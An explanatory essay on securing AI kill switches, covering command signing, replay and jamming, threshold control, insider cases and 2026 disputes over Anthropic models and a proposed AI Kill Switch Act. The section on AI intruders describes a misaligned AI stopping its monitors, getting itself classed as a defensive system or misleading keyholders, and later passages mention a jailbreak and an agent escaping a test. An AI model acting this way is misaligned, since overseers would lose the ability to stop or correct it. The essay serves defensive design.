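An AI company can't put a physical key on every server that runs its model, but it can sign its commands. The issuer of a command uses a secret number, the private key, to calculate a signature from the exact contents of the command. Every receiver holds a matching public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one, so thieves who take a receiver apart find nothing that helps them forge a command. If the receivers held a shared password instead, thieves could extract it and forge commands, and a designer with 70,000 devices on freight trains has to assume that somebody will take one apart.

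But a signature protects only the parts of a command that it covers. Suppose a duty engineer stops a model at 03:05. A sound command would have six fields, shown here with illustrative contents.

| Field | Example | Attack it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Duty engineer, Europe | Misuse of a valid key outside its owner's authority |
| Target | Model A, European servers | Redirection to another system |
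| Action | Stop inference | Substitution of a different action |
| Sequence number | 4,812 | Replay of an old command |
| Expiry | 03:15 today | Late delivery of a command that never arrived |
| Signature | Calculated from the other five fields | Forgery and alteration |

The signature blocks plain forgery, and the Polish signals and the end-of-train flaw involve nothing more than that. Without a signature, an attacker can fill in all the other fields. The signature has to cover those fields together, or an attacker could keep a genuine signature and change the target.

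The receiver uses the issuer field to look up the right public key and to check what that key's owner may stop. An engineer responsible for Europe therefore can't stop the service in Asia, even with a valid signature.

In a redirection attack, the attacker sends a genuine command to the wrong system. For example, many companies would want to test their switch every week on a spare copy of the model. If the test command contained only "stop" and a signature, anyone who recorded it could send it to the live service. The action field prevents a similar attack, in which the attacker turns a command to slow one customer down into a command to shut the model off.

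An attacker can record a real stop command and replay it later without forging anything. The signature is still valid because the company made it. To prevent this, the receiver stores the highest sequence number it has acted on and ignores any command whose number is not higher. Commands that restart the model need sequence numbers too. Otherwise, an attacker can undo every stop by replaying an old restart command, and the kill switch fails when it is needed. Where several engineers can issue stops, each needs a separate count, since two people who press at the same moment might otherwise use the same number.

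Sequence numbers don't protect against an attacker who intercepts a stop command before it arrives and releases it a week later. The receiver has never seen that number, so the command looks new. An expiry time prevents this if the receiver's clock is right.

Each of these checks can also reject a genuine stop command. If the receiver's clock runs fast, a fresh command looks stale. If the company rebuilds a broken console and its count restarts at 1, the receiver ignores every command until the count passes 4,812, so the switch may not work in an emergency. The engineer therefore needs an immediate reply stating whether the model has stopped and, if not, which check failed. The receiver should sign the reply too, because a forged "stopped" would lead the engineer to believe the model had stopped when it was still running.

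Signing stop commands does not protect against someone who has stolen the private key. It also doesn't help when text in material an AI reads causes it to stop, because nobody has issued a command whose signature could be checked.

### Jamming

A signature can show that a stop command is genuine but doesn't ensure that it arrives. Someone who jams a radio channel, cuts a cable or floods a network with traffic blocks a signed command as easily as an unsigned one. Signing can make flooding slightly easier, because each signature takes computing time to check and a stream of invalid commands might keep the receiver too busy to process the real one.

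Digital radio would therefore prevent pranksters from stopping Poland's trains, but a jammer could still keep a driver's warning from reaching other trains. Jamming is harder than forging a stop command, because one forged message is enough to stop a train, while jamming has to continue for as long as the emergency lasts. A transmitter that stays on is also easier for the police to find.

The usual defences are to repeat the command, to send it by a second path that shares nothing with the first, and to treat a missing reply as a failure. A freight train already has a second path, since the driver can let air out of the brake pipe from the locomotive. The designer also has to choose what a receiver does when it receives no signal. A jammer can force a shutdown if the receiver is set to stop the machine, or block a real stop command if it is set to keep the machine running.

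### The case against authentication

A factory stop button works because anyone nearby is allowed to press it, and radio-stop is designed on the same principle. A driver who sees a car on the tracks has seconds to warn other trains, which may belong to another company or have arrived from abroad that morning. Each authentication check adds another way for the warning to fail, since a key can expire, a driver can forget a password, or the login service can go down along with other systems.

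A simple rule makes the comparison explicit. Let f be the number of forged stops that authentication would prevent in a year, and C_stop the cost of each. Let d be the number of real emergencies a year, e the added chance that authentication makes the stop fail, and C_miss the cost when it does. Authentication pays if

f × C_stop > d × e × C_miss.

In an illustrative AI service, authentication prevents one forged stop every ten years (f = 0.1). Each forged stop would cost $10 million, so authentication saves an average of $1 million a year. A real emergency comes every two years (d = 0.5), and authentication blocks one genuine stop in a hundred (e = 0.01). If a missed stop costs $100 million, blocked stops cost an average of $0.5 million a year, and authentication saves money overall. If a missed stop costs $1 billion, that average rises to $5 million, and authentication loses money. The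 break-even point is $200 million per missed stop.

The rule can't settle by itself whether to authenticate stop commands, because hardly anyone could say whether the worst thing a runaway AI agent might do would cost $100 million or $1 billion. It is more useful for working out how reliable the authentication has to be. If a missed stop costs $1 billion, the two sides balance at e = 0.002, so a company should get its checks to block fewer than one genuine stop in 500 before using them.

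Login and approval checks also delay real stops. If the checks take six minutes and the emergency does $20 million of damage an hour, each real stop costs $2 million more. At one emergency every two years, that is $1 million a year, which cancels the whole benefit of the checks even if they never cause a stop to fail.

The rule also leaves out the price of the equipment, which is small for a new system but can decide whether to upgrade an old one. Spread over twenty years, Smith's $7 billion comes to $350 million a year. If a forged stop of one freight train costs $100,000 (another illustrative figure), the new radios would have to prevent 3,500 of them a year to justify that expense, and CISA had no reports of any. This makes the industry's reluctance look less foolish. But the radios would also justify the expense if they prevented one coordinated attack costing the country $10 billion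 about every 28 years. They would also prevent forged commands that make brakes fail, which the rule does not count. Ondas expects them to help railways run longer trains as well, so the security benefits need not justify the whole expense.

The hardest number to estimate is f, because past incidents are a poor guide to it. Attackers act when they have a reason to, whereas faults occur at a fairly steady rate. In effect, the railway association argued in 2016 that f was zero because nothing had happened yet. Attackers also choose when to act, so a forged stop is likely to do more damage than an accidental one. Routine tests are a poor guide to e because an attacker can lock the engineers out of their accounts beforehand.

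Much of the conflict between preventing forgery and stopping quickly goes away if the designer separates checking the message from checking the person. Computers can sign and verify a command in a small fraction of a second, but making a tired engineer prove who they are at three in the morning is slow and unreliable. A company could instead keep an unlocked console in a staffed control room that signs a stop command for whoever presses the button. Nobody outside the room could forge the command, and anyone inside could send it immediately.

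Anyone who got into the room could then stop the service, as the contractor did at California's grid operator. The company can limit the damage by having that button stop only, for instance, one model in one region for half an hour, and by requiring a personal login for any broader stop. This works poorly for an agent already running in every region, because the button stops only some of its copies and the engineer still has to log in to stop the rest.

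## Insiders, stolen keys and shared control

A login identifies the account that issued a stop command, but not the person using it or their reasons. Signing the command doesn't reveal these either, so a receiver that rejects every forgery will still accept a command from someone using a stolen key or an insider misusing their own.

### A hundred cars in Austin

Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, fitted the cars it sold with devices that let its staff block the ignition over the internet when a buyer fell behind on payments. Staff could also sound the horn to help repossession agents find a car they believed the owner was hiding. In early 2010, customers began to call because their cars would not start, or because the horn would not stop until they disconnected the battery. The dealership at first suspected mechanical problems. Police later arrested a 20-year-old whom the dealership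 had fired, and accused him of using a former colleague's password to disable more than 100 cars (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*).

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*, the dealership had closed the man's own account when he left. That was the right procedure, but it couldn't keep out someone who knew another working password. According to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010), the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords.

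One employee's password gave access to about 1,100 customers. Staff who block a few overdue cars a week don't need the power to block a hundred, and a daily limit would have stopped the intruder early without hindering staff. A check against the payment records might have worked less well, because an intruder who can edit those records can make any customer look overdue. Before the calls began, staff had noticed somebody altering the records, so that one 2009 car appeared to belong to the dead rapper Tupac Shakur.

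### An off switch in every home

In the same year, Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Who controls the off switch?* that energy companies were about to create the same weakness on a national scale. They noted on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that Britain planned to replace 47 million gas and electricity meters with smart meters that companies could turn off remotely. The companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who did not pay. Moving such a customer to a prepayment meter took court orders and home visits, and staff sometimes faced violence. With a smart meter, the company could make the change from an office.

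Until then, anyone who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations, transmission lines or substations, which the industry was learning to defend. The meters gave attackers a way to cut the supply without touching any of these. In the scenario that worried Anderson and Fuloria most, an attacker takes over the central control system and tells every meter to cut the supply. A second command then replaces the meters' cryptographic keys with new ones that the energy companies don't have, so the companies can't simply send a command to switch everything back on. Electricians and householders have to wire around the meters by hand, and people die from cold, failed medical equipment or electric shocks. Replacing the meters takes years. Anderson and Fuloria thought that a hostile state, terrorists, climate activists, extortionists or a disgruntled former employee might attempt such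 an attack.

Protecting the "off" command alone would not prevent this, because other commands can have the same effect. An enormous price increase would use up a prepaid balance almost at once. A malicious or faulty software update could disable the meter completely. A meter manufacturer's key for signing updates is therefore at least as dangerous as an energy company's key for cutting off customers. So is any key that certifies new energy companies, since a thief could use it to certify a fake one.

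Somebody has to be able to switch homes back on after an attacker has captured an energy company's key. For this recovery, Anderson and Fuloria borrowed the idea of shared control from nuclear weapons. One option is to store the public keys of all six big energy companies in every meter, so that customers of a hacked company can sign up with another. Companies would then have a reason to guard their keys, since a careless company would lose customers. But each company's key could then be used to control every meter, so a thief would need only one of the six to black out everybody.

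The paper therefore suggested that a takeover should need two companies, or one company and the regulator. The regulator's equipment might normally allow only a few thousand takeovers a day. This limit would slow an attack, but it would slow the recovery just as much. At 5,000 a day, reconnecting the four million customers of one hacked company would take more than two years. The regulator would therefore need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, which an attacker would also want to find.

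They also proposed a backup key for each manufacturer, perhaps locked in a bank vault and released only when the regulator applied to a court. This helps after a theft, but it does less against a problem they raised themselves, an activist who takes a job at the company, because that person can misuse the replacement key too.

Several of their ideas don't depend on keys. A meter could give the household fourteen days' notice before it moved to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect. A button on the meter could release an emergency reserve of about 20 kilowatt-hours, a couple of days' supply for many homes. The reserve would be limited because a button that always restored the supply would make electricity easy to steal. During shortages, instead of cutting customers off, a company could charge those who had agreed to it ten times the usual price, and they could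 switch to their own batteries. The last idea seems the most valuable, because it removes a legitimate reason to switch off many homes at once.

### What two countries did about it

The Netherlands abandoned the remote off-switch in smart meters. Following a decision by the economics ministry, *Release Notes DSMR4.2.2* (2014), from the Dutch grid operators' association Netbeheer Nederland, forbids any breaker or valve in a smart meter. According to Van Aubel and Poll, in *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, the grid operators had recognised that attackers might disconnect households, hospitals or police stations. A software update permanently disabled the switch in older meters, except for some that could not be updated. Van Aubel and Poll could not establish how many. The operators include those meters in a periodic risk analysis, presumably because replacing them would cost more than the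 risk seemed to justify. Disconnecting any other customer again requires a visit from an engineer.

Britain kept the switch in its smart meters and added controls. According to Computer Weekly, an unnamed official told the Financial Times in 2016 that every British meter used the same encryption key, so one theft could expose them all. The official also said that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had added further protection. Parliament's science committee found GCHQ's involvement reassuring, according to Wired-Gov's *Government not clear on smart meter benefits*. Techdirt's *UK Government Says Smart Meters Can Definitely Be Trusted* (2016) was more sceptical, because Parliament was about to give GCHQ wider powers to hack equipment.

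The British rules now include a limit close to Anderson and Fuloria's. Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection Procedures* require each energy supplier to state in advance how many critical commands of each type, such as disconnections, it expects to send in a given period. The network operator holds back any commands above that number until the supplier signs a file that releases or deletes each one. A supplier that has set no limit gets a limit of zero. According to Smart Energy Code Company's *Threshold Anomaly Detection*, the operator also sets its own limits on the total from all suppliers, which matters if an attacker has captured several of them.

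A thief with a supplier's command key can disconnect only a limited number of homes, unless the thief can also raise the limit. Raising it requires a file signed with a separate key issued to an authorised officer. If the new limit looks inconsistent with the operator's guidance, the operator telephones a senior officer at the supplier to confirm it. In practice this is a form of shared control, although the supplier can still do routine work without asking anyone.

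The limits count commands that cross the network, so they don't protect against code that is already inside the meter. Nick Hunn, a technology consultant quoted in ITPro's *Government's smart meter project could be a security risk*, pointed out that a programmer at a metering company could insert code to turn off every meter on a set date a year later. He also warned that suddenly disconnecting so many homes would itself damage the grid, a risk that a random delay in each meter could reduce. The limits can also make a legitimate shutdown fail. If the government ordered emergency power cuts through the meters, the operator's system would hold back most of the commands unless somebody had raised the limits first.

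### The phone kill switch

American phone companies had a similar argument in the 2010s over a switch that lets owners disable a stolen phone remotely. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, at first resisted laws requiring the switch, arguing that it would make phones easier to hack, but later supported the idea. Minnesota passed the first such state law, and California was the first to require that the switch be on by default, from July 2015. Smartphone thefts in San Francisco fell by half between 2013 and 2017.

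The explanation is plausible, because a phone that nobody can use is worth little to a thief. But a fall in one city over four years doesn't show how much the switch contributed, since policing, reporting habits or the resale market may also have changed. The California law took effect about halfway through the period, so it cannot explain any earlier fall, though switches that manufacturers had already introduced might. Comparing thefts of phones with and without the switch in the same city and year would give better evidence, as would checking whether thefts of laptops and cameras, which had no such switch, also fell.

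The fall in thefts also has no bearing on CTIA's original fear. Thefts could halve while hackers locked thousands of phones, and a decade without a mass lockout would show only that nobody had yet managed one or wanted to. The phone switch does have one clear advantage over the dealership's, because each owner's password stops only one phone. An attacker would need to steal a hundred passwords to stop a hundred phones, unless they broke into the central service that passes the commands on. Smart meters have a similar weakness.

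### Approval by three of five

If an AI service has one central switch, the company can use threshold control to split authority among people, though not by device. In the simplest version, key holders sign the command separately, and the receiver acts once it has valid signatures from at least t of the n holders.

Another version splits a single private key into shares. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets a different point on the curve. If the curve is a parabola, any three points determine it and reveal the key, but two points reveal nothing, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both. But some computer has to combine the shares, and whoever controls that computer gets the whole key. Newer schemes avoid this by producing a signature without assembling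 the key.

Suppose a company has five holders and requires three. Each is reachable with probability 0.9 when a real emergency comes, and each key has a 0.02 chance of compromise in a given year (illustrative figures, like the others in this example). A real stop lacks approval if no holder answers, or only one, or only two:

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.00856, or about 0.86%.

The 5 and the 10 count the ways of choosing which one or which two people answer. An attacker needs three, four or all five of the keys:

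10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.000078, or about 0.008%.

| Approvals needed | Real stop lacks approval | Attacker has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 9.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.00008% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.0000003% |

A single keyholder would give a 10% chance of missing a real stop and a 2% chance of misuse, so three of five is much better for both. Two of five may be better still. If a real emergency happens every two years, requiring three approvals instead of two raises the annual chance of missing a real stop by about 0.4 percentage points and lowers the annual chance of misuse by slightly less. The third approval is worth having only if an illegitimate stop would do more harm than a missed one. That could be true of a model that hospitals depend on, but is probably false of an experimental agent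 with internet access.

The value of 0.9 also depends on how long the company can wait. If each holder has only a 40% chance of answering within five minutes at night, a requirement for three of five approvals will not be met in time 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single holder. When each holder's chance of answering is below 50%, requiring a majority makes timely approval less likely than relying on one holder.

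### What the keyholders share

The figures in the table assume that the holders' keys are compromised independently, as the voting formulas did for valves and sensors. If one compromise in twenty instead comes through something all five holders share, such as the same signing app, the chance of misuse when three of the five keys are required rises from 0.008% to about 0.11%, roughly fourteen times as much.

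An administrator account that can reset all five logins weakens the protection more, because it can be used to authorise a stop on its own. If that account has the same 2% chance of compromise, the company's risk is back to what it was with a single keyholder. A shared login service can also block a legitimate stop. If all five keyholders log in through a service that is down 1% of the time, the chance that a stop lacks approval more than doubles, to 1.8%.

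In November 2017, software shared by hundreds of digital wallets caused one of the most expensive failures of this kind. Ethereum is a network that maintains a digital currency, ether, and runs small programs called smart contracts. Parity, a software company, offered a wallet contract that released its ether only when the holders of several private keys approved. According to *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019), each wallet held little code and passed most of its work to one shared library contract.

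Parity had put the library into service without giving it an owner. On 6 November a user known as devops199 called its set-up function, which made the first caller the owner, and then ordered the library to destroy itself. The user wrote, "I accidentally killed it," in a GitHub thread titled *anyone can kill your contract*. The wallets no longer had the code they needed to move money. Parity counted 587 of them, holding 513,774 ether, according to its post-mortem as quoted by Sophos. Hacking Distributed's *Parity Proposals' Potential Problems* (2017) put the value at $242 million that December.

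Both of the user's commands were valid under the library's own rules, and nobody had stolen a wallet key. Each wallet's approval requirement made no difference because the code that counted approvals was gone. Another participant in the thread noticed that the new owner had set the number of required signatures to zero.

Proskauer's *When smart contracts are outsmarted* recounts that somebody had warned Parity in August and recommended that the company run the set-up function itself. Parity treated this as an improvement for a later update, although it would have taken a single call. The library also did not need a self-destruct function. Ethereum users commonly destroy contracts they have finished with to reduce the load on the network (Fortune, 2017), but hundreds of other people's wallets were still using this one.

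The stop also could not be reversed under Ethereum's existing rules. Parity proposed changing them to let someone place new code at a destroyed contract's address. That would have rescued the money, but anyone who can replace the code at an address also has power over everything that relies on it, much as the energy company that could rescue a rival's meters also had power over them. *Ai-Driven Vulnerability Analysis in Smart Contracts* (2025) still describes the ether as permanently inaccessible.

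Separately written software might not have helped. After an earlier attack on Parity's wallets in July 2017, Hacking Distributed's *Parity's Wallet Bug is not Alone* (2017) reported that another company, BitGo, had made the same mistake in its own code.

### When the intruder is an AI or a rival

A kill switch for AI systems could also attract intrusion by competitors and misaligned AIs. A competitor could be a company that would gain customers from an outage or a state that wants to disable an adversary's models. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might use the switch to stop the models that monitor it or other AIs that obstruct it.

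In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments should build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide, in effect a global kill switch. Among some 400 research questions, they ask how to protect it from human hackers, illegitimate authorities and a misaligned AI that shuts off other AI activities. They also ask how many false alarms would be acceptable in return for fewer missed dangers, but leave both questions open. They argue that the switch is needed because uncontrolled AI could cause human extinction, and somebody who accepts that would tolerate many false stops. Security would still matter to that person, because an intruder who controls the switch may be able to block a real halt as well as order a false one.

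If one command stops every AI system, it also stops those that defenders use to find intruders, possibly just when defenders need them. If these systems are exempt, a misaligned AI has a strong reason to get itself classed as a defensive system or to run on the defenders' servers.

Threshold control helps against an AI intruder only if the key holders are also independent of it. An agent that maintains the signing software, or has access to all five holders' laptops, could approve a stop without persuading anyone. It might not even need the keys. If all five holders ask the same AI system whether an alert is genuine, a wrong answer can lead them all to approve or refuse a stop in good faith. A company can keep AI agents off the devices that hold the keys and have some holders check the evidence without AI help. Those holders will take longer to answer, though, and at night a delay of a few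 minutes was enough to make three of five worse than one.

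## Company and government power to switch off AI models

Keeping intruders away from a kill switch does not stop authorised people from using it for mistaken reasons or in bad faith, because their orders still carry a valid signature. Two American disputes in 2026 concerned this problem, and both involved Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In June, a government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users. In the other dispute, the Pentagon feared that Anthropic would switch off a model that American forces were using.

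### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending software against attack.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for every user because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. Its other models kept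 running.

This stop had the same parts as any other. The trigger was the government's reading of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly issued the directive, so stop authority apparently lay with him. The control channel was a letter, and Anthropic's own staff were the component that acted on it.

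On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a first group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts this group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Fable 5 had been out for only three days before the suspension, so few users can have depended on it, and the older Claude models were still available. Anthropic apologised for the disruption but did not estimate how much work it had interrupted. The loss may have mattered more to the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence. The government wanted to keep the model's abilities from attackers, but the suspension also left these organisations without it for at least two weeks.

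### Why everybody lost access

The directive treated Americans and foreigners differently, but Anthropic had no way to tell them apart. An AI company typically knows which account a request comes from, how the customer pays and which network address they use, but none of these shows nationality. Blocking foreign addresses would have missed foreign nationals living in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Some customers also build a model into their own products, so one account may send questions from thousands of people the AI company doesn't know.

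The operator can therefore switch off the model only for groups of users it can tell apart, and it has to include every group that might contain someone the order covers. If it can't distinguish the users the order covers from the rest, it has to switch off the model for everyone.

Suppose a service has a million users in the United States, of whom 100,000 are foreign nationals. Without a nationality check, an order against foreign nationals also cuts off 900,000 citizens. With a check that wrongly rejects 5% of citizens and wrongly accepts 1% of foreign nationals, it cuts off only 45,000 citizens. But 1,000 foreign nationals keep access, so a company whose order allows no exceptions might cut everyone off anyway. The check would also take time to build and leave the company holding a large store of identity documents that thieves would want. With some notice, the June shutdown might have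 been narrower, but the models would have stayed available in the meantime.

Nationality was a poor match for the danger, because an American could use the Amazon researchers' technique as easily as a foreigner. It would have been better to block the technique itself, but on 12 June Anthropic had no filter that reliably did so. By the end of the month it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and an older model then answers them. These are also false stops, but each affects only one request.

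### Two accounts of the reason

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, bypassing their safeguards against misuse. According to Bove, Lutnick wrote after the controls ended that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. When Just Security published its analysis, the government had released neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips to China, but none had been nearly this broad.

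Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments", but it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

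Anthropic's account is more specific than the government's, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the company's tests, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Outsiders can't test the government's account in the same way without seeing its evidence. Officials lifted the controls after Anthropic built a new filter, but that doesn't show which account is correct. They would have done so if the danger was real, and they might also have done so to save face if they had overreacted.

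### The Pentagon and the vendor's switch

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop the two prohibitions, and in early March the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which excluded its products from sensitive systems.

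Emil Michael, an under secretary, gave the official justification in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The Pentagon said in a court filing, quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, that the company might do so if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Anthropic said it had no objection to that use.

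Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, answered in a sworn declaration that "Anthropic does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch,'" as quoted in *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The company repeated the point to an appeals court in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. The switch used in June would not work here because, according to Ramasamy's declaration, Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, which runs it on systems that Anthropic cannot enter. The company can't see what users type, and the model doesn't change while it runs. To alter it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anybody uses it.

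| What Anthropic can do | On its own servers | On the Pentagon's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off every user at once | Yes, as in June 2026 | No |
| Suspend one user | Yes | No |
| Change how the model behaves | Yes, for example by adding a filter | Only through a new version, which the Pentagon tests first |
| Decline to supply the next version | Yes | Yes |

The government did not dispute Anthropic's lack of access. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government's lawyer argued at a hearing in March that Anthropic might manipulate future updates. Judge Rita Lin wondered why questioning a customer would suggest that a company "might build in a kill switch". She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the record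 contained no technical explanation of how the company could disable Claude during an operation. It set the designation aside as unlawful, partly because the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, could review that designation. Two of the three judges upheld it on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law as covering anybody who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority answered Anthropic's denial that it had a kill switch by noting that the company shapes Claude's behaviour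 each time it trains a new version, and added that the Pentagon cannot use systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the request will probably succeed, since the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, with one designation void and the other in force.

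The majority's concern about updates has some basis, because a supplier with no off button can still withhold the next version or train it to refuse certain work, much as the maker of a smart meter can disable it with a software update. But this kind of switch is slow, since the old version keeps running until the Pentagon decides to replace it. Every other AI supplier has the same power, so excluding Anthropic only moves the risk to a competitor. Testing new versions and keeping the old one available would reduce the risk from every supplier.

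Denying the supplier a switch also means that Anthropic could not stop Claude if it began to misbehave on a classified network. The Pentagon would depend entirely on its own staff and switch.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Some members of Congress want to require AI companies by law to keep such a switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

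The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement would exclude a model in its first months. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025, so the bill would not have covered it in June 2026 unless the whole Claude family counts as one technology. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and could close this gap.

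A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern"
- shut the system down

Suspending a use pattern comes closest to what was needed in the June emergency. But a law can't give a company the ability to recognise the pattern, and Anthropic took about two weeks to train a filter for one technique. The bill also makes no exception for copies that a customer runs on its own systems, though the department could add one in its rules. Without one, Anthropic might have to give the Pentagon's copies of Claude the remote switch that the Pentagon feared.

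The department could order a stop once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term covers conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and a system's concealment of its abilities or actions from a monitor. The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This category has no minimum harm threshold, so an agent that deleted the wrong files might qualify.

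The definition is also too narrow in places. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might not have covered this breach, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, though a lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agent escaped. The June directive would also have been hard to issue under the bill, because a report that users can get round a safeguard is not an incident in which the model has done harm or escaped control.

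The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, could order a stop. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement, so this is not threshold control. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. Inspectors would check its compliance, and the secretary would report to Congress.

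The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken stop could last a week before anybody had to defend it. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit, but the Pentagon case shows how long that can take. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic filed its petition on 9 March and made an emergency request to suspend the designation two days later. The court took four weeks to refuse that request and 200 days from the petition to rule on the case, even on an accelerated schedule. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a court moving at that pace would not have ruled before it ended.

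A stop could also disrupt hospitals, power companies and other critical infrastructure. The bill requires the department to consider this disruption, and gentler measures such as throttling or moving users to an earlier version, when it writes the rules on what companies must be able to do. It does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders, which must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. That test leaves out the harm the stop itself would do.

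### The missing security requirement

The bill as introduced doesn't require a company to protect its switch from intruders, or the government to prove that an order is genuine. The duty to confirm a stop and the inspection afterwards both guard against the switch failing when someone tries to use it. Interfering with a shutdown is a covered incident, but the bill doesn't expressly cover an intruder using the switch to take a working service offline, so the company might not have to report it.

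The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, which could cover security. But these are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, 90 days later than the rules requiring the switch. Some companies might therefore build a switch before the department has published any guidance on securing it.

The penalties make this gap more dangerous. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company at the bill's revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so its staff would have good reason to obey a doubtful order before checking it, and a forger would rely on that. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its system would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in the maximum fine. The government could still sue such a company.

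The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires both a way to stop an AI system and protection against attacks, but only for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or helping to run a power grid. Under Article 14, the person overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Article 15 requires the same systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use or performance, which should include attacks through the stop button.

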